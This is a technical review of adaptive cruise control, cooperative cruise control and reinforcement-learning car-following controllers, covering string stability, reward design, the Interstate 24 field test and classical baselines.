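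Whether ACC is worse than a human driver is less settled. Humans are string unstable too. In a 2008 Japanese experiment, 22 drivers on a circular track produced a traffic jam with no outside cause. Korbmacher and colleagues think commercial ACC often does worse than people. But Motoring Research's *Adaptive cruise control could kill the phantom traffic jam* reported that Ford and Vanderbilt University compared drivers with and without ACC on a closed course and concluded that ACC could reduce such jams. Gunter's team, which is partly based at Vanderbilt, cautions in both of its studies that its results do not settle the comparison.

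All the detailed measurements so far come from cars built before 2020, and newer systems may behave differently. The Joint Research Centre has since turned to cars that steer as well as control their speed, in *Experimental investigation of the multianticipation mechanism*. It still describes commercial ACC as having long reaction times and poor string stability. The study looks at whether such cars respond to more than one vehicle ahead, which could do part of the work of a radio link. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2022), in *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity*, propose this as a way to make ACC string stable without any communication. (A much larger road test, with 100 cars, used a learned controller.)

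### What a short line of cars can prove

The firmest results in this literature are the findings that ACC is string unstable at short gap settings. A single disturbance that grows is enough to show that a line of cars is string unstable, but tests in which disturbances shrink can't prove that it is stable, because a disturbance might still grow if it were slower or larger, or if the line were longer. The findings of instability also rest on direct measurements of cars from many manufacturers, and no model is needed to see that the last car slowed by 25 mph.

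The evidence for string instability is weaker at long following-gap settings. In the electric sedan's tests, the slowest regular oscillation had a period of about 60 seconds. At the longest setting, the fitted model amplifies a swing of that period by less than 2 per cent. For a 1 m/s swing, that is under 0.02 m/s, while two GPS receivers mounted on the same car disagreed by 0.06 m/s on average. Averaging over many cycles would help, but the finding of instability depends on the model's predictions for 100-second swings, which the tests barely included. Testing a line of cars would not easily settle the question either, because even the worst swing grows by only 4.5 per cent per car, or about a third over seven followers.

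It is hard to say how far to trust the model. Gunter and colleagues fitted a model to each of seven cars using a quarter of the oscillation data, then checked it on the rest. The speeds matched well, but the gaps matched less well. The largest gap error was 9.5 m, for the hybrid, which brakes strongly and accelerates weakly, whereas the model assumes the same response in both directions. Several of the fitted delays were 0.99 s, just under the fitting program's 1 s limit, so the best values may lie above it. In the 2020 journal version, Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that one form of model may not suit every car equally well. These problems are unlikely to change the result for the cars in the table, which miss the threshold by more than half, but they would matter for a car close to it.

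Applying one car's results to another is also risky. The simulated platoons above failed after four cars with one model and not at all with another, which suggests that commercial ACC systems differ quite a lot. Kan and Lee, however, justify testing a limited choice of cars by saying that these systems behave similarly.

Small steering corrections and a 1 per cent slope kept the cars' speeds oscillating on the Hungarian disc, even when the leader was trying to hold a constant speed. The oscillations were larger towards the back of the line. At 30 km/h, the force from such a slope is comparable to the car's rolling and air resistance. A ratio measured between two cars therefore includes disturbances that did not come from the car in front.

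### CACC trials

Tests of CACC have been smaller. According to Korbmacher and colleagues, one of the first was in 2004, when de Bruin and colleagues drove three communicating vehicles and saw the followers brake in anticipation. In the Netherlands, after the three-car tests of H-infinity controllers, Ploeg worked with Xing and Nijmeijer on a controller that compensates for the car's actuator delay. In 2018 they reported that it was string stable at a headway of only 0.1 s, which adds 3 m to the standstill distance at motorway speed. They tested it with two real cars under controlled conditions and simulated longer platoons.

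A two-car test gives one measurement of the speed gain. In theory, that is enough to assess string stability if every car is identical and responds linearly. But the follower in such a test responds to a leader driving a planned profile, whereas the second follower in a real platoon responds to another follower, whose motion includes its own corrections and the effects of sensor noise.

The California PATH programme is the only one of these groups to have compared ACC and CACC on the same cars. It began in 2010 with two cars on the road and three on a test ground, at headways down to 0.6 s, and later tested the four Infinitis. In that later test, braking tripled from the first car to the fourth under factory ACC, growing by 44 per cent per follower, and shrank under CACC. In a second paper, Milanés and Shladover (2014) compared the factory ACC, the PATH CACC and a standard model of human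 driving on four cars. ACC amplified even mild speed changes by the leader, and CACC did not. In a passage that AA4CC quotes, they described ACC policies that use only the car ahead as "inherently unstable when applied to real vehicles". This description fits every production system tested at a short headway, but it is too general, because in theory ACC can be string-stable at a long enough headway.

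The improvement is impressive because CACC outperformed ACC at about half the following distance. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the radio. The factory designed the ACC and PATH's researchers designed the CACC, so the two systems differed in their control laws as well as their data. Some of the improvement may have come from better gains. Separating the two effects would require running the same control law at the same headway, with the messages switched on and off.

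The Crash Avoidance Metrics Partners, a consortium of carmakers, brought together eleven companies for a project funded by the US Federal Highway Administration from August 2014 to February 2015. They included Ford, General Motors, Honda, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen. The final report, *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015), is a feasibility study and contains no vehicle tests, although it is sometimes listed with the road trials. It proposes two phases of further work. In the first, engineers would record production ACC with and without V2V data to establish a baseline, and build a simulator. In the second, they would test control algorithms on real hardware connected to a simulation and then on a small fleet.

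The consortium distinguished between using radio messages only to damp disturbances, with the same gaps as ordinary ACC, and using them to shorten the gaps as well. Shortening the gaps raises most of the safety questions. A preliminary hazard analysis identified risks when a car enters or leaves CACC control and when a fault occurs while the cars are close together.

### Where deployment stands

CACC remains largely a research technology. In 2020 the journal version of the seven-car study noted that cars on the market did not yet have the connectivity CACC requires, and in 2022 Donà and colleagues still described the necessary communication as "not currently available". In 2025 Korbmacher and colleagues called adoption limited in practice and doubted that CACC would spread widely in the near future, and the Joint Research Centre's multianticipation study described the market adoption of connected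 cars as "struggling".

The reasons are partly commercial. The first buyers of CACC cars get almost no benefit from the system, because the car ahead will seldom have a compatible radio. The American consortium's plans also assumed DSRC, so after the switch to C-V2X any successor would have to use a different radio. Massow and colleagues' 2026 work on retrofitting older cars is one attempt to address the shortage of equipped vehicles, but it is still research.

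Peloton Technology, a Californian company that developed radio-linked following for pairs of trucks, ended operations in 2021, although truck fleets had once looked like the easier market. It is unclear how much truck operators use platooning outside trials in 2026.

Learned controllers can therefore be compared with two existing baselines. Production ACC is common on the road, and researchers can fit a model of it to public recordings, but it is string unstable at short gaps and so not hard to beat. CACC is a more demanding baseline, but no such system is widely sold, so researchers have to build one from a published formula, and its performance depends on how carefully they choose the gains and headway.

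## How learned controllers are trained and how they have compared

Designers of learned controllers usually choose a reward instead of gains, and what the reward measures strongly affects whether the controller damps disturbances.

### One training setup

Hart, Okhrin and Treiber (2021), in *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning*, describe a fairly typical setup in full. Every 0.1 s, their neural network receives the follower's speed, its acceleration, the speed difference between the two cars, and the gap. It returns an acceleration between −9 m/s² (about the hardest braking possible on a dry road) and 2 m/s². The network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, which gives it about 1,250 adjustable parameters, compared with two gains in the ACC law from the earlier sections.

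A program also simulates the lead car, whose speed varies randomly but tends to return to 7.5 m/s. The speed never exceeds 16.6 m/s (60 km/h), and sometimes the car stands still for a few seconds. Each training episode lasts 50 s. A random process can generate any number of different lead cars, which is useful because a network trained on a few recorded trajectories may do badly behind a car that drives differently.

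At every step the program scores the follower:

reward = safety term + 0.5 × gap term − 0.004 × (jerk/2)²

Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, in m/s³. The gap term peaks at 1 when the gap equals 2 m plus 1.5 s of travel, the same r + hv spacing policy. At 15 m/s that gap is 24.5 m, and a follower at half that distance gets a gap term of 0.61. The term falls much more slowly when the gap is too long, so a follower gains little by rushing to catch up.

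The safety term depends on the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. Hart and colleagues divide the closing speed by the time to collision to get a braking rate b, and subtract tanh((b − 2)/9) whenever b exceeds 2 m/s². A follower closing at 10 m/s with 20 m left has a time to collision of 2 s, so b is 5 m/s² and the penalty is 0.32. The penalty starts early, because constant braking at half of b would be just enough to avoid contact. Other designers penalise the time to collision directly. *Adaptive Kalman-based hybrid car following strategy using TD3 and CACC* (2023) penalises any value between 0 and 2.7 s.

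The training algorithm uses two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor controls the car's acceleration, with random noise added so that it tries different values. The critic learns to predict how much reward will follow from a given acceleration in a given situation, and the algorithm shifts the actor's parameters towards accelerations with higher predicted reward. The average reward peaked after about 8,900 episodes, or 124 hours of simulated driving. Hart and colleagues call the training "quite unstable" and planned to switch to a steadier algorithm.

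The algorithm multiplies a reward by 0.95 for every step of delay, so a reward 2 s ahead counts for 36 per cent of its value and one 10 s ahead for 0.6 per cent. The swings that cause trouble in a line of cars often have periods longer than 10 s.

### What the reward leaves out

Every term in this reward concerns one follower and the car ahead of it, so the reward barely penalizes string instability. For example, the ACC controller used as an example earlier, at a headway of 0.6 s, enlarges the worst swing by 13 per cent per car. Suppose it is scored with the same reward, with the desired gap set to match, while the leader's speed swings by 1 m/s around 15 m/s. The first follower's spacing error peaks at about 0.6 m, which lowers its gap reward by less than 1 per cent at any moment. Its jerk penalty is negligible and its safety term is zero. By the tenth follower the speed swing has grown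 to 3.5 m/s, but even that car's gap reward never falls by as much as 10 per cent.

In a car without lag, the reward is compatible with string stability, because the follower with the highest gap reward keeps its gap at exactly r + hv and so damps every swing. But it scores so little above a string-unstable follower that an unstable training run could easily miss the difference. With lag and a stronger penalty on jerk, the highest-scoring policy may leave some swings undamped.

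*Robust Longitudinal Control for Vehicular Autonomous Platoons Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that most earlier learned CACC controllers were trained with rewards that were weighted sums of errors in position, speed and sometimes acceleration. Their main goal was zero steady-state spacing error rather than string stability. The 2023 controller that combines learning with CACC includes a term called a stability reward, but this penalises only the speed difference between the leading car and the follower. A follower can keep that difference small and still amplify a slow oscillation in speed.

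Designers have tried several ways to bring the rest of the line into the score:

- *Partially Connected Automated Vehicle Cooperative Control Strategy with a Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds a penalty for violating string stability, based on a dampening ratio that compares disturbances along the platoon.
- *Bilateral Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Better-than-human Car Following Model* (2022) adds the time to collision and time headway of the car behind.
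- *Enforcing Cooperative Safety for Reinforcement Learning-based Mixed-Autonomy Platoon Control* (2024) gives all the automated cars a shared string-stability reward and weighs it against each car's own reward.

The second of these protects only one car further back, so it rewards damping less directly than the other two. Even a direct penalty can only reduce amplification of the disturbances that occur in training. A policy trained behind leaders that brake for a few seconds is not penalized for amplifying swings that take a minute.

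*SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026) applies a similar idea to traffic prediction rather than control. It forecasts the trajectories of vehicles in a platoon, and its training penalises forecasts in which disturbances grow from one vehicle to the next.

### Imitation, single-agent and multi-agent training

A network can also learn without a reward, by imitating recorded driving. The training program feeds it situations from the recordings and adjusts its parameters until its accelerations match the driver's. Hart and colleagues object that such a network copies human driving, including its faults. Human drivers amplify disturbances, for example, so a network that copied them accurately would too.

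The network can instead imitate a good controller. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes how Zhe Fu trained a network this way for the Interstate 24 test described below. The "expert" it imitated was a classical feedback controller that used live data about traffic further down the road, while the network had only data from its own car and the car ahead. A known weakness of imitation is that small errors take the car into situations missing from the recordings, where the network makes larger errors. Fu therefore let the network drive in simulation and recorded what the expert would have done in each new situation. Over ten simulated scenarios, the expert saved 16.6 per cent of energy and the network 14.5 per cent. The test organisers did not put this network on the road.

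In single-agent training, one car learns while everything around it follows fixed rules. Engineers then copy the trained policy into every follower to build a platoon. This is simple, but the policy was not trained to follow a copy of itself. In multi-agent training, several cars learn together and can share a reward for the whole platoon. But each car's surroundings change as the others learn, and it is hard to tell whose action produced the shared reward.

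*Analysis and Simulation of Cooperative Buffer Strategies for Traffic Wave Mitigation* describes training controllers for 15 to 25 cars on a 220 m ring road, where the average gap is about 10 m with 15 cars and 4 m with 25. The cars have the same kind of network and the same reward but separate parameters, and a single-agent algorithm trains them one after another. A growing wave travels around the ring and back to the car that started it, so amplification eventually affects every car's own reward.

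### Two comparisons from before 2025

Early comparisons are now history, but two of them show what a learned follower gained over older methods and how researchers judged string stability.

In *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019) tested both methods on ACC with a time headway of 1 s and an actuator lag of 0.1 s. Both used the same cost function, an equally weighted sum of spacing error, commanded acceleration and jerk. They trained the reinforcement learning policy behind a car that always kept a constant speed, starting each episode with a random spacing error of up to 5 m and a speed difference of up to 5 m/s. Training took 37 minutes on a desktop computer. Different runs gave slightly different policies, so they trained three and kept the best.

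Lin and colleagues calculated the lowest possible cost for each whole episode. The learned policy's cost was 5.8 per cent above this optimum, averaged over 75 starting conditions like those in training. The predictive controller, with a 5 s prediction horizon, matched the optimum almost exactly. They then simulated cars cutting in by starting with gaps 10 to 20 m too short. The learned policy's cost rose to 17.2 per cent above the optimum, and it did worse at shorter starting gaps. The predictive controller still matched the optimum, because it uses the model to compute a solution for each new situation.

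Those tests used a perfect model of the car. When Lin and colleagues added a delay that neither controller had been designed for, the two performed about equally up to 0.2 s. At 0.4 s the predictive controller oscillated around the target while the learned policy settled. They also tested both on a detailed model of a Toyota Prius following standard driving cycles:

| Driving cycle | Extra cost of predictive control over the learned policy | Largest jerk, learned | Largest jerk, predictive |
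|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 52% | 2.8 m/s³ | 13.7 m/s³ |
| City | 7.5% | 13.7 m/s³ | 24.0 m/s³ |
| Aggressive | 22% | 22.6 m/s³ | 31.3 m/s³ |

The learned policy did better because it drove more smoothly, but the predictive controller kept closer to the desired gap on all three cycles. In the city, the predictive controller's largest error was 1.4 m, compared with 7.4 m for the learned policy. A designer who cared mostly about spacing could therefore have chosen different weights and found that the predictive controller did better.

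Lin and colleagues acknowledge that more robust forms of predictive control exist. Their predictive controller also lacked the usual hard limits on the gap, because they could not impose such limits on the learned policy. Simulating one episode in Python took 0.7 s with the learned policy and 182 s with predictive control using the 5 s horizon. The study included only one follower, so it provides no evidence about string stability.

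Hart and colleagues tested a line of five cars, each running a copy of their policy, behind a leader generated by the random process used in training and, separately, behind a leader recorded in city traffic in Naples. In both cases the variance of acceleration fell from the leader to the last follower. They also trained policies for time gaps of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 s, and accelerations decreased along platoons that mixed the three policies in any order. In another test, a leader braked at 9 m/s² to a full stop, and the follower stopped safely, braking at no more than about 5 m/s².

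They conclude that the policy is "unconditionally string stable", but a test with five followers and two leaders cannot establish that. Acceleration variance is also a poor measure of slow swings. For the same change in speed, a swing with a period of 6 s contributes a hundred times as much variance as one with a period of 60 s, so a policy could damp the fast swings, amplify the slow ones and still pass. The simulated cars also delivered every commanded acceleration without lag. Under that condition, the example ACC law is string stable too at a headway of 1.5 s, so the result does not distinguish the network from a simple formula.

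For a baseline, Hart and colleagues used the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that traffic researchers commonly use to simulate human drivers:

acceleration = a[1 − (v/v_d)⁴ − (s*/gap)²]

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v_d the driver's desired speed and s* the desired gap, which increases when the car is closing in on the one ahead. The researchers fitted the IDM to a real driver in Naples and used the same desired speed, gap and acceleration limits in the learned policy's reward. The policy scored 2 per cent more reward than the IDM, as expected, because it was trained to maximise that reward. It also reproduced the real driver's gaps slightly better, with a squared error about 7 per cent lower. In separate tests behind 15 recorded leaders, the shortest time to collision was nearly the same, at 1.99 s for the policy and 2.04 s for the IDM.

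Later work used longer platoons but often tested them in a similar way. *Autonomous Platoon Control with Integrated Deep Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (2022) optimises each car's own performance, then checks string stability with a single manoeuvre in which the leader briefly accelerates at 2 m/s². Spacing and speed errors shrank from each follower to the next, up to the fourth.

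### The Interstate 24 test

The largest road test of a learned car-following controller took place near Nashville, Tennessee, in November 2022. The CIRCLES consortium put 100 Nissan Rogues into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 to see whether they could smooth out stop-and-go waves. Jang and colleagues described the test in a journal article, *Reinforcement Learning-Based Oscillation Dampening* (2025).

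The cars drove separately among human drivers, not as a platoon, and exchanged data with a central server rather than with one another. The server ran a program called the Speed Planner, which suggested target speeds based on commercial traffic data. These data arrived about three minutes late and gave averages over road segments 500 to 800 m long. The system was therefore connected but wasn't CACC, because the server could warn a car of a jam ahead but not that the next car had just braked.

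**Training on recorded trajectories.** An instrumented car had recorded its speed on this stretch of road in all kinds of traffic. In the simulator, a lead car replayed one of these recordings, followed by the learning car and then 24 cars driven by the IDM, with parameters that made them string unstable. The recorded waves therefore grew along the line unless the learning car damped them. This setup runs quickly because it avoids simulating a whole motorway. Jang and colleagues set some recordings aside for evaluation.

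Their first policy commanded accelerations between −3 and 1.5 m/s². Its inputs were the car's current and recent speeds, the speed of the car ahead, the gap, and the Speed Planner's targets for points up to 1 km ahead. The first of several reward versions penalised only the learning car's fuel use and acceleration, and the simulated cars learned to open huge gaps or crash, which avoided further penalties. A penalty for leaving a permitted range of gaps did not stop the crashes, and most policies worsened fuel economy.

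The key change was to include the fuel used by the 24 cars behind in the reward as well. Together with a longer training horizon, this ended the crashes and raised fuel economy across the group by 20 per cent. The policy still kept the largest gap allowed, so Jang and colleagues added a small penalty on the gap. The final reward has no explicit term for string stability, but a growing wave makes the following cars accelerate and brake more, which uses fuel, so penalizing their fuel use indirectly penalizes amplification.

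**Safety overrides.** Two fixed rules could override the acceleration policy. If the gap exceeded both 120 m and 6 s of travel, the car had to accelerate. If the time to collision fell below 6 s, it had to brake at 3 m/s². The program calculated time to collision with the car's speed overstated by 13 per cent plus 1 m/s, because two cars travelling at equal speeds have an infinite time to collision however close they are. At 30 m/s, this kept the car at least 30 m behind a leader driving at the same speed. The reward penalised reliance on either rule.

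Only a few of the available cars accepted acceleration commands, so for the field test Jang and colleagues trained a second kind of policy that adjusted the factory ACC's settings, as a driver would. It chose a maximum speed and one of three gap settings (roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 s), and the ACC still did the car-following. The policy received no information about the distance to the car ahead, only whether there was one within about 80 m.

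This gave the network less control, but it let the team use nearly 100 cars and left collision avoidance to the manufacturer's system. After test drivers complained, the team kept the speed setting between 20 and 73 mph and no more than 15 mph below or 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second. The final version used one network below 60 mph and another above it.

**Simulated results.** With the acceleration policy in 5 per cent of the cars, the fuel economy of 200 simulated vehicles improved by 12.7 per cent behind one recorded leader. The policy left longer gaps than the IDM did, and used the extra space to slow gently when a wave arrived. Jang and colleagues then compared the ACC-based policies with a family of hand-designed controllers called Microaccel, with 4 per cent of the cars automated. The ranges below cover two versions of the Speed Planner, and all savings are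 relative to traffic made up entirely of IDM cars:

| Controller | Fuel saved, bottleneck | Fuel saved, shockwave | Fuel saved, free flow | Change in speed, free flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed A | 4.0–4.9% | 9.3–10.7% | 14.5% | −12% |
| Hand-designed F | 1.1–1.3% | 12.2–14.9% | 15.7–15.8% | −15% |
| Learned A | 3.5–4.3% | 13.3–14.3% | 25–27% | −22 to −25% |
| Learned, low-speed network | 6.7–8.2% | 18.5–23.2% | 25–29% | −28 to −34% |
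| Learned, as deployed | 2.9% | 17.5–23.0% | about 0 | about 0 |

The hand-designed controllers did about as well as some of the learned ones. Hand-designed A slightly beat learned A at the bottleneck, and hand-designed F matched learned A in the shockwave. The low-speed network clearly beat them all in congestion, but it slowed everyone by around 30 per cent in free-flowing traffic, so the team used a separate network above 60 mph. The deployed combination kept most of the benefit in the shockwave, but saved less fuel than hand-designed A at the bottleneck. Jang and colleagues based these figures on very few leader trajectories, so differences of a point or two mean little.

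FollowerStopper, an older hand-designed controller, is another point of comparison. It drives at a chosen speed while the gap is comfortable, slows when the gap falls below 6 m, and commands a stop below 4.5 m. Those thresholds apply when the car isn't closing in on the one ahead, and they rise to 15 m and 7.5 m at a closing speed of 3 m/s. In an experiment that Stern and colleagues published in 2018, human drivers on a circular track produced stop-and-go waves, and a single car using FollowerStopper then reduced speed variance by 50 to 80 per cent and fuel use by 20 to 40 per cent.

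FollowerStopper works best when given the right speed. Lichtlé compared it with a learned policy in a simulation of a Californian motorway, with a tenth of the cars automated and traffic further ahead moving at 5 m/s. The learned policy reduced fuel use by 25 per cent and beat FollowerStopper. When the traffic ahead moved at other speeds, the two did about equally well, although only FollowerStopper was given the correct speed each time. Matching FollowerStopper without that information is a stronger argument for learning than a small lead on the training task.

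In the week of road tests, more than 80 cars ran the unmodified factory ACC on Monday, and bad weather kept the main fleet off the road on Tuesday. The learned controller ran from Wednesday to Friday, but the server went offline for about ten minutes on Wednesday and responded slowly or not at all on Thursday. Friday was the only day when all 100 cars ran it without a reported fault. Several bugs were unrelated to the network. For example, the controller was supposed to run only when the cars were driving west, but GPS noise gave some of them the wrong direction while they were stopped in traffic.

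A system of 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of road tracked about 600,000 vehicle trajectories each morning. To estimate the test cars' effect, Jang and colleagues grouped vehicles by their distance behind the nearest active test car, because traffic varies too much from day to day for a simple comparison with traffic without the test cars. Vehicles closer behind a test car had a smaller spread of speeds and a lower rate of fuel use. On Friday, in slower traffic, the combined spread of speed and acceleration, measured as the area of a fitted ellipse, was about 16 per cent smaller within 300 m of a test car than between 300 and 600 m.

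These patterns are consistent with the cars damping waves, but they have other possible explanations. Vehicles close behind a test car were also slower on average, and a slower car usually burns less fuel per second even if it burns no less per mile. Dense traffic also puts more vehicles close behind each test car, so closeness may partly reflect congestion. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say that further analysis could change them.

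The test showed that a network trained in a simple simulator can run in 100 ordinary cars on a busy motorway. It did not measure string stability or directly compare the learned policy with a hand-designed one on the road.

### Learned platoon control in 2025 and 2026

Recent research on learned platoons often uses the network for something other than car-following. In *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic* (2026), several connected cars learn when to change lanes so that they end up behind one another, while conventional ACC and CACC controllers handle the car-following.

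In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic*, Yin, Kasmi and Farhi (2026) divide the work similarly. Their network guides a car from a lane of mixed traffic to the back of a platoon in the next lane. Every half-second, the network selects either a lane change or one of five accelerations from −2 to 2 m/s². Once the car is in the platoon's lane, a classical CACC closes the gap to about 5 m. With the best of three learning algorithms, the car completed about 98 per cent of joins and collided in fewer than 1 per cent. Even one collision in several hundred joins would be far too many on a real road. An external safety controller prevented the collisions, although its interventions could make joining less efficient. The study compared learning algorithms and did not test whether the platoon damps disturbances.

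*Platooning Connected, Autonomous, and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does consider stability, but its network selects which vehicles belong to a platoon. A platoon can include cars without radios, as long as an automated car nearby can measure their motion and pass the data on. Longer platoons carry more traffic, but disturbances can spread further through them, so the network has to balance the two. When more than a tenth of the vehicles were connected and automated, the network improved the study's stability criterion by 51 per cent.

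That figure does not show that the platoons were string stable, since a platoon can improve a great deal and still amplify disturbances. The simulation also assumes no delay in delivering messages or in forming and dissolving platoons. The first assumption matters because late messages lengthen the minimum headway.

Other networks still control the acceleration themselves. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026), a single automated car drives among simulated human drivers. The reward favours smooth driving, high speed and small variations in speed, so damping is part of the reward. The study is mainly about how to transfer such a policy from simulation to real cars. Like the Interstate 24 controllers, the policy is meant to calm human traffic, not to achieve the short gaps of a CACC platoon.

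Qin and colleagues' literature review mentions two studies closer to CACC. Yang et al. (2025) compared single-agent and multi-agent learning for fuel-efficient CACC in platoons that include human drivers. The learned policies set the accelerations. Hua et al. (2025) had each car learn without a central trainer and reduced the amount of data the cars had to exchange during learning. *DCT-MARL* (2025) also uses multi-agent learning, for platoons whose communication topology can change.

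Comparing results across such studies is difficult because the test conditions differ so much. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, lists several platoon controllers that their developers tested only in their own simulators, including a CACC system in which the cars learn what to communicate. The main studies described here vary just as widely:

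| Study | Job of the network | Vehicles | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Acceleration, headway 1 s | 1 follower | Predictive control |
| Hart and colleagues | Acceleration, headway 1–2 s | 5 followers | IDM |
| Jang and colleagues | Speed and gap settings of factory ACC | 100 cars in traffic | IDM and hand-designed controllers, in simulation |
| Yin and colleagues | Joining a platoon | 1 joining car | Other learning algorithms |
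| Qin and colleagues | Membership of platoons | Mixed traffic | Other platooning rules |

None of the five compares a learned follower with a well-tuned CACC law at the same short headway, with the same lag and message delay, and measures the speed gain over a range of frequencies. Without such a test, it is hard to say how much learning adds to CACC. Whether the baselines in the existing comparisons were fair is a separate question. Some researchers avoid this comparison by training a network only to correct a classical controller, as in *Residual Learning-Based Control of Vehicle Platoons with ℓ2 Stability Guarantees* (2026). Others restrict the network so that they can prove string stability instead of testing for it.

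## Why classical controllers serve as the baseline

"Baseline" can mean three things in research on learned car-following. A classical controller may be a benchmark, which researchers run on the same task to compare results. A benchmark never has to drive a real car, so it can have serious faults as long as they are known. The classical controller may also be a starting point whose command a residual controller corrects, in which case it has to be good enough that small corrections suffice. Or it may be a fallback that takes over when the learned controller fails and has to keep the car safe at that moment.

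### The case for a formula

An engineer can read a formula, compute its speed gain at every frequency, work out how much lag and delay it tolerates, and reproduce its failures. All of this is harder with a network of a thousand parameters. The two-gain ACC law has these advantages, but they are weaker for classical controllers in general.

Carmakers rarely publish their controllers' formulas, and even a published controller can be hard to interpret. Openpilot, the open-source system that Zhou and colleagues studied, has a predictive planner that minimises a weighted sum of four costs, with weights of 5 for time to collision, 0.1 for distance, 10 for acceleration and 20 for jerk. The weights are public, but a reader can't tell from them whether the car amplifies disturbances.

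An engineer can compute the gain at all frequencies for a linear controller, but has to simulate a predictive controller, just as for a network. The string-stability condition that Korbmacher and colleagues give, b² − c² ≥ 2a, applies to any smooth function of the gap and the two speeds, including a simple network. The ACC law's three sensitivities are constant, but a network's change with speed and gap, so the engineer must repeat the check at each of the network's steady states, and each check covers only small swings around that state.

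The known limits under lag and delay are limits of a model. Openpilot's simpler planner shows how much this matters. It sets a target speed of

v₀ + k(gap − r − hv₀),

where k sets how quickly the planner corrects the gap. If the car reaches its target speed at once, the line is string stable whenever kh is at most 2, which almost any sensible setting satisfies. If the car instead approaches the target with a time constant T, string stability requires

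T ≤ h − kh²/2.

With h = 1 s and k = 0.5 per second, T can be at most 0.75 s for string stability. Zhou and colleagues give 1 as a typical proportional gain for the low-level controller. Used alone, that gain makes T equal to 1 s, and the line of cars then amplifies slow swings by up to 3 per cent per car. Doubling the gain halves T and restores string stability. Simulating only the planner would therefore produce a baseline that performs better than the car it represents.

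The failures of a controller defined by a formula are easy to reproduce because the control law, gains, headway and lag fit in a few lines of text. Lin and colleagues found that retraining a network from a published description gives a slightly different policy each time. But a network is just as reproducible if its developers release its parameters, and many production ACC systems cannot be reproduced at all.

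A proof of string stability also does not rule out collisions. *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees* (Theodosis, Samii and Bekiaris-Liberis, 2026) gives an example with h = 1 s, k1 = 2 and k2 = 0.1. This ACC law passes the energy test, because h²k1 + 2hk2 is 2.2. But hk2 is only 0.1, so it fails the paper's condition for avoiding collisions, hk2 ≥ 1, which is also the condition for overdamped string stability. Failing this condition does not make a crash certain. If the car ahead stopped instantly from 20 m/s, the follower would stop about 1 m inside the standstill distance and then reverse.

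A classical controller isn't necessarily safe. Production ACC, for example, is usually string unstable at short gaps. It can still serve as a baseline because its behaviour is known. Anyone can check that the ACC law with the example's gains and a headway of 0.6 s enlarges the worst swing by 13 per cent per car. But a network that outperforms a string-unstable controller may still be string unstable itself. To show that learning adds something, the network has to outperform the best classical controller available for the same job.

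### A strong baseline from 2026

Theodosis and colleagues designed a controller that would be a good candidate. It computes the acceleration as

a = (v₀ − v)/h + β·χ(v)·σ(H).

H is the spacing error, gap − r − hv, and β is a gain. The function σ(H) roughly equals H when the error is small and levels off when the error is large, so a big gap does not cause violent acceleration. The factor χ(v) is zero at a standstill and at the speed limit, and positive in between.

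The guarantees follow from how the spacing error changes. The gap changes at the rate v₀ − v and the desired gap at h times the acceleration, so

dH/dt = (v₀ − v) − ha = −hβ·χ(v)·σ(H).

The speed of the car ahead has cancelled out. Whatever that car does, the error never grows or changes sign. If the gap starts longer than hv, it stays longer than hv, and the cars cannot collide. Near zero speed and near the speed limit, χ(v) switches off the spacing correction, which keeps the speed between zero and the speed limit.

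Once the error is gone, only the first term remains, so the follower's speed is its predecessor's speed passed through the filter 1/(hs + 1). Theodosis and colleagues prove string stability directly for the nonlinear equations, using both the energy and the peak measure. Each follower's speed deviation is at most its predecessor's plus an amount that depends only on the follower's own starting errors.

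All of this assumes that the car delivers the commanded acceleration immediately. The proof limits the command only to about 49 m/s², or five times the acceleration of gravity, with the settings of the replay described below. Normal driving needs far less, because a follower with no spacing error never brakes harder than the car ahead, but the follower must be able to brake as hard. In the earlier emergency stop from 30 m/s, the leader brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower can manage only 6 m/s². With this controller, the follower would need a gap of about 28 m to avoid a crash. At a headway of 0.6 s, it has 20 m and hits the leader at about 10 m/s.

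The main proof does not cover actuator lag either. In simulation, the platoon still damped disturbances when the lag was 0.05 to 0.15 s, much shorter than the 0.5 s typical of trucks. Theodosis and colleagues describe a second version that compensates for the lag, but it needs the predecessor's acceleration by radio, which makes it a form of CACC. The guarantees hold exactly for this version only if the car's initial acceleration matches the formula.

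For a realistic test, they took 200 seconds of an OpenACC recording from the AstaZero proving ground, in which four production ACC cars followed a fifth. They kept the leader's recorded motion and replaced the followers with simulated cars at a headway of 0.6 s. Some of these simulations used the nonlinear controller, and others used the ordinary ACC law with k2 = 1/h. Lower values are better on all four measures:

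| Measure | Recorded cars | ACC law | Nonlinear controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk (closing speed squared, divided by distance) | 32.2 | 2.08 | 2.07 |
| Discomfort (jerk squared) | 265 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| Fuel use | 1,658 | 1,462 | 1,459 |
| Speed differences, squared | 674 | 44.7 | 43.8 |

The simulated followers removed the stop-and-go waves and used 12 per cent less fuel. However, they had perfect sensors and no lag or delay, so the comparison with real cars exaggerates the benefit of the control law. The comparison between the two control laws is fairer and shows almost no difference, since σ(H) is nearly equal to H when spacing errors are small. A learned controller tested on such a recording should therefore have to beat the simple ACC law, not just the production cars.

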